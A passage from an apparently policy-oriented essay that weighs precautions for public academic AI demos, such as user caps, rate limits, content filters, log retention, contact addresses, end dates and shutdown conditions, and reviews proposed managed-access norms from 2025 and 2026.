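**A cap on users** limits harm in a predictable way. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. If 500 people have three conversations each, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of them will get such an answer. In a million conversations, there would be about 100 such answers. But with the cap, the team has at most about a 14% chance of discovering the fault. A good solution is to raise the cap in stages, each time only after somebody has read a sample of the conversations from the previous stage.

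**Rate limits** work well against bulk abuse but don't prevent a single bad answer. Kilcher's bots wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours. He was running his own copy of the model, so no host could have slowed him down, but with a demo that allowed each visitor 50 replies a day, he would have needed 300 accounts or internet addresses. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on decisions about releasing powerful models, recommends that companies offering hosted access measure how often people evade account controls. A small lab could at least look for sudden bursts of similar prompts.

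Researchers have tested **content filters** more directly than the other seven controls. Dinan and colleagues tried three detectors on 500 examples from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A list of offensive words caught only 7% of the unsafe messages, because people can be very offensive in polite language. Perspective, a ready-made service for detecting toxic text, caught 35%. A classifier trained on conversations caught 49%, but about three in ten of the messages it flagged were harmless.

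These figures are from 2021, and filters have improved since. BlenderBot 3's filter did far better after Meta retrained it on messages from the demo. The 2021 results are still a good reason for a team to test a filter on its own visitors' language before relying on it. Inadequate filters also contributed to the closure of the Alpaca demo.

The argument for **short log retention** relies on general reasoning about privacy, since the best-known demo failures involved what the systems wrote, not leaked records. If a demo has 1,000 conversations a day, a team that deletes them after 30 days never holds more than about 30,000, compared with 365,000 after a year if it keeps everything. But deletion can destroy useful evidence. Meta, for example, needed several months of BlenderBot's conversations to improve the model. A team could delete most of its logs each month and keep a small sample of failures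 after removing personal details by hand.

**A named contact** takes little effort to provide and is easy to justify. BlenderBot's users flagged very few of its offensive replies, so a contact address can't replace reading the logs. But it can help people outside the conversation, such as a researcher whose name appears on an invented paper. The address should belong to the lab rather than to a student who may leave. Someone also needs the authority to act on complaints quickly. Hugging Face took four days to restrict access to GPT-4chan after Oakden-Rayner's first public warning.

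**An end date** mainly deals with neglect. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, ask who will maintain an academic system once the students and lead researchers have moved on. For many demos, the answer is nobody. An end date forces the team to decide again whether the page is worth keeping. The drawback is that someone who reads the paper two years later can't try the system, though a recorded set of inputs and outputs would preserve some of its value.

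**Shutdown conditions** are most useful if the team writes them before the demo has an audience that the team would be reluctant to lose. For hosted models, the Partnership on AI recommends separate criteria for restricting use, suspending it for repairs and retiring the model permanently. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* similarly recommends that a release memo specify what would reopen the decision.

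A university lab could write its conditions for closing a demo in half a page. For example, it might agree to suspend a health chatbot after one confirmed piece of dangerous medical advice, and to restrict access if more than 1% of a weekly sample of replies is offensive. Reading 300 replies at 20 seconds each takes 100 minutes. If the true rate of offensive replies were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. There is no good evidence yet on whether written conditions lead to faster closures, but Hugging Face's four days of debate suggest that they could.

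A small lab probably can't implement all eight precautions well. A rate limit, a contact address and an end date would be enough for a low-risk translation demo that keeps no logs. A chatbot that discusses medicines needs much more, starting with a clear rule for when to stop the demo and access restricted to a small group.

### Norms proposed in 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals concern powerful models and downloadable weights, and they generally treat hosted access, including demos, as the cautious option. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, suggests that developers let only verified researchers download the riskiest open-weight models. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", a closed environment with limited access.

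Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic threats. The paper sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and recommends that only tools at the lowest level be fully open to everyone. Users of higher-level tools would have to show that they are legitimate, but the checks could be less strict for those who use a tool through the developer's server, where the developer can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place.

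Some scientific services already work this way. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences, requires users to provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. Carter and Butchello also warn that the rules must be fair to legitimate users in different circumstances. A small lab can easily check for an institutional email address, but this excludes independent researchers and doesn't show that a student with a university account has good intentions.

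Such checks would be excessive for most academic demos. They also address a different danger from the one Dinan and colleagues had in mind. A biologist with a verified account may be unlikely to misuse a tool, but a verified adult can still believe a chatbot's bad advice about medicines. Teams running public demos need to consider vulnerable visitors as well as malicious ones.

Publication rules only weakly encourage precautions. *Narrative Paradoxes in LLM Inference* (2026) reproduces a checklist with a question about whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The checklist gives usage rules, restricted access and filters as examples, and calls for a "best faith effort" from authors. The paper's answer is "Yes", based on written guidelines and recommendations. The question covers data and models, so a team could easily overlook a web page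 that gives strangers access to somebody else's model.

The demonstration tracks at ACL 2026 and EACL encourage teams to put systems online. A team that used the same website for its ACL submission in February and its live presentation in July would need to keep it running for more than four months. Wilder and Zhou describe a related problem in research meant to benefit society, where reviewers reward projects that have both a new method and a working deployment. They think this tempts researchers to "toss ML models over the fence". They want journals and conferences to give credit for good work that nobody has deployed yet, and they want more rigorous studies of deployed systems.

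Stricter norms could also do harm. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn that restricting access to research can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups and countries. This concern is weaker for demos, since a team can restrict access to its demo and still publish its methods. Whittlestone and Ovadya also suggest that some disagreements about openness come from disagreements about whether restrictions work. If another team will release the same system next month, restricting access achieves little unless the delay gives people time to prepare.

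Financial incentives may do more than another checklist. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access rules. In early 2026 NTI was still planning to define the risk levels clearly and to build a platform showing how managed access could work. For ordinary academic demos, a university or funder could similarly pay for hosting if the team names a contact, sets an end date and writes down the conditions under which it will stop the demo.
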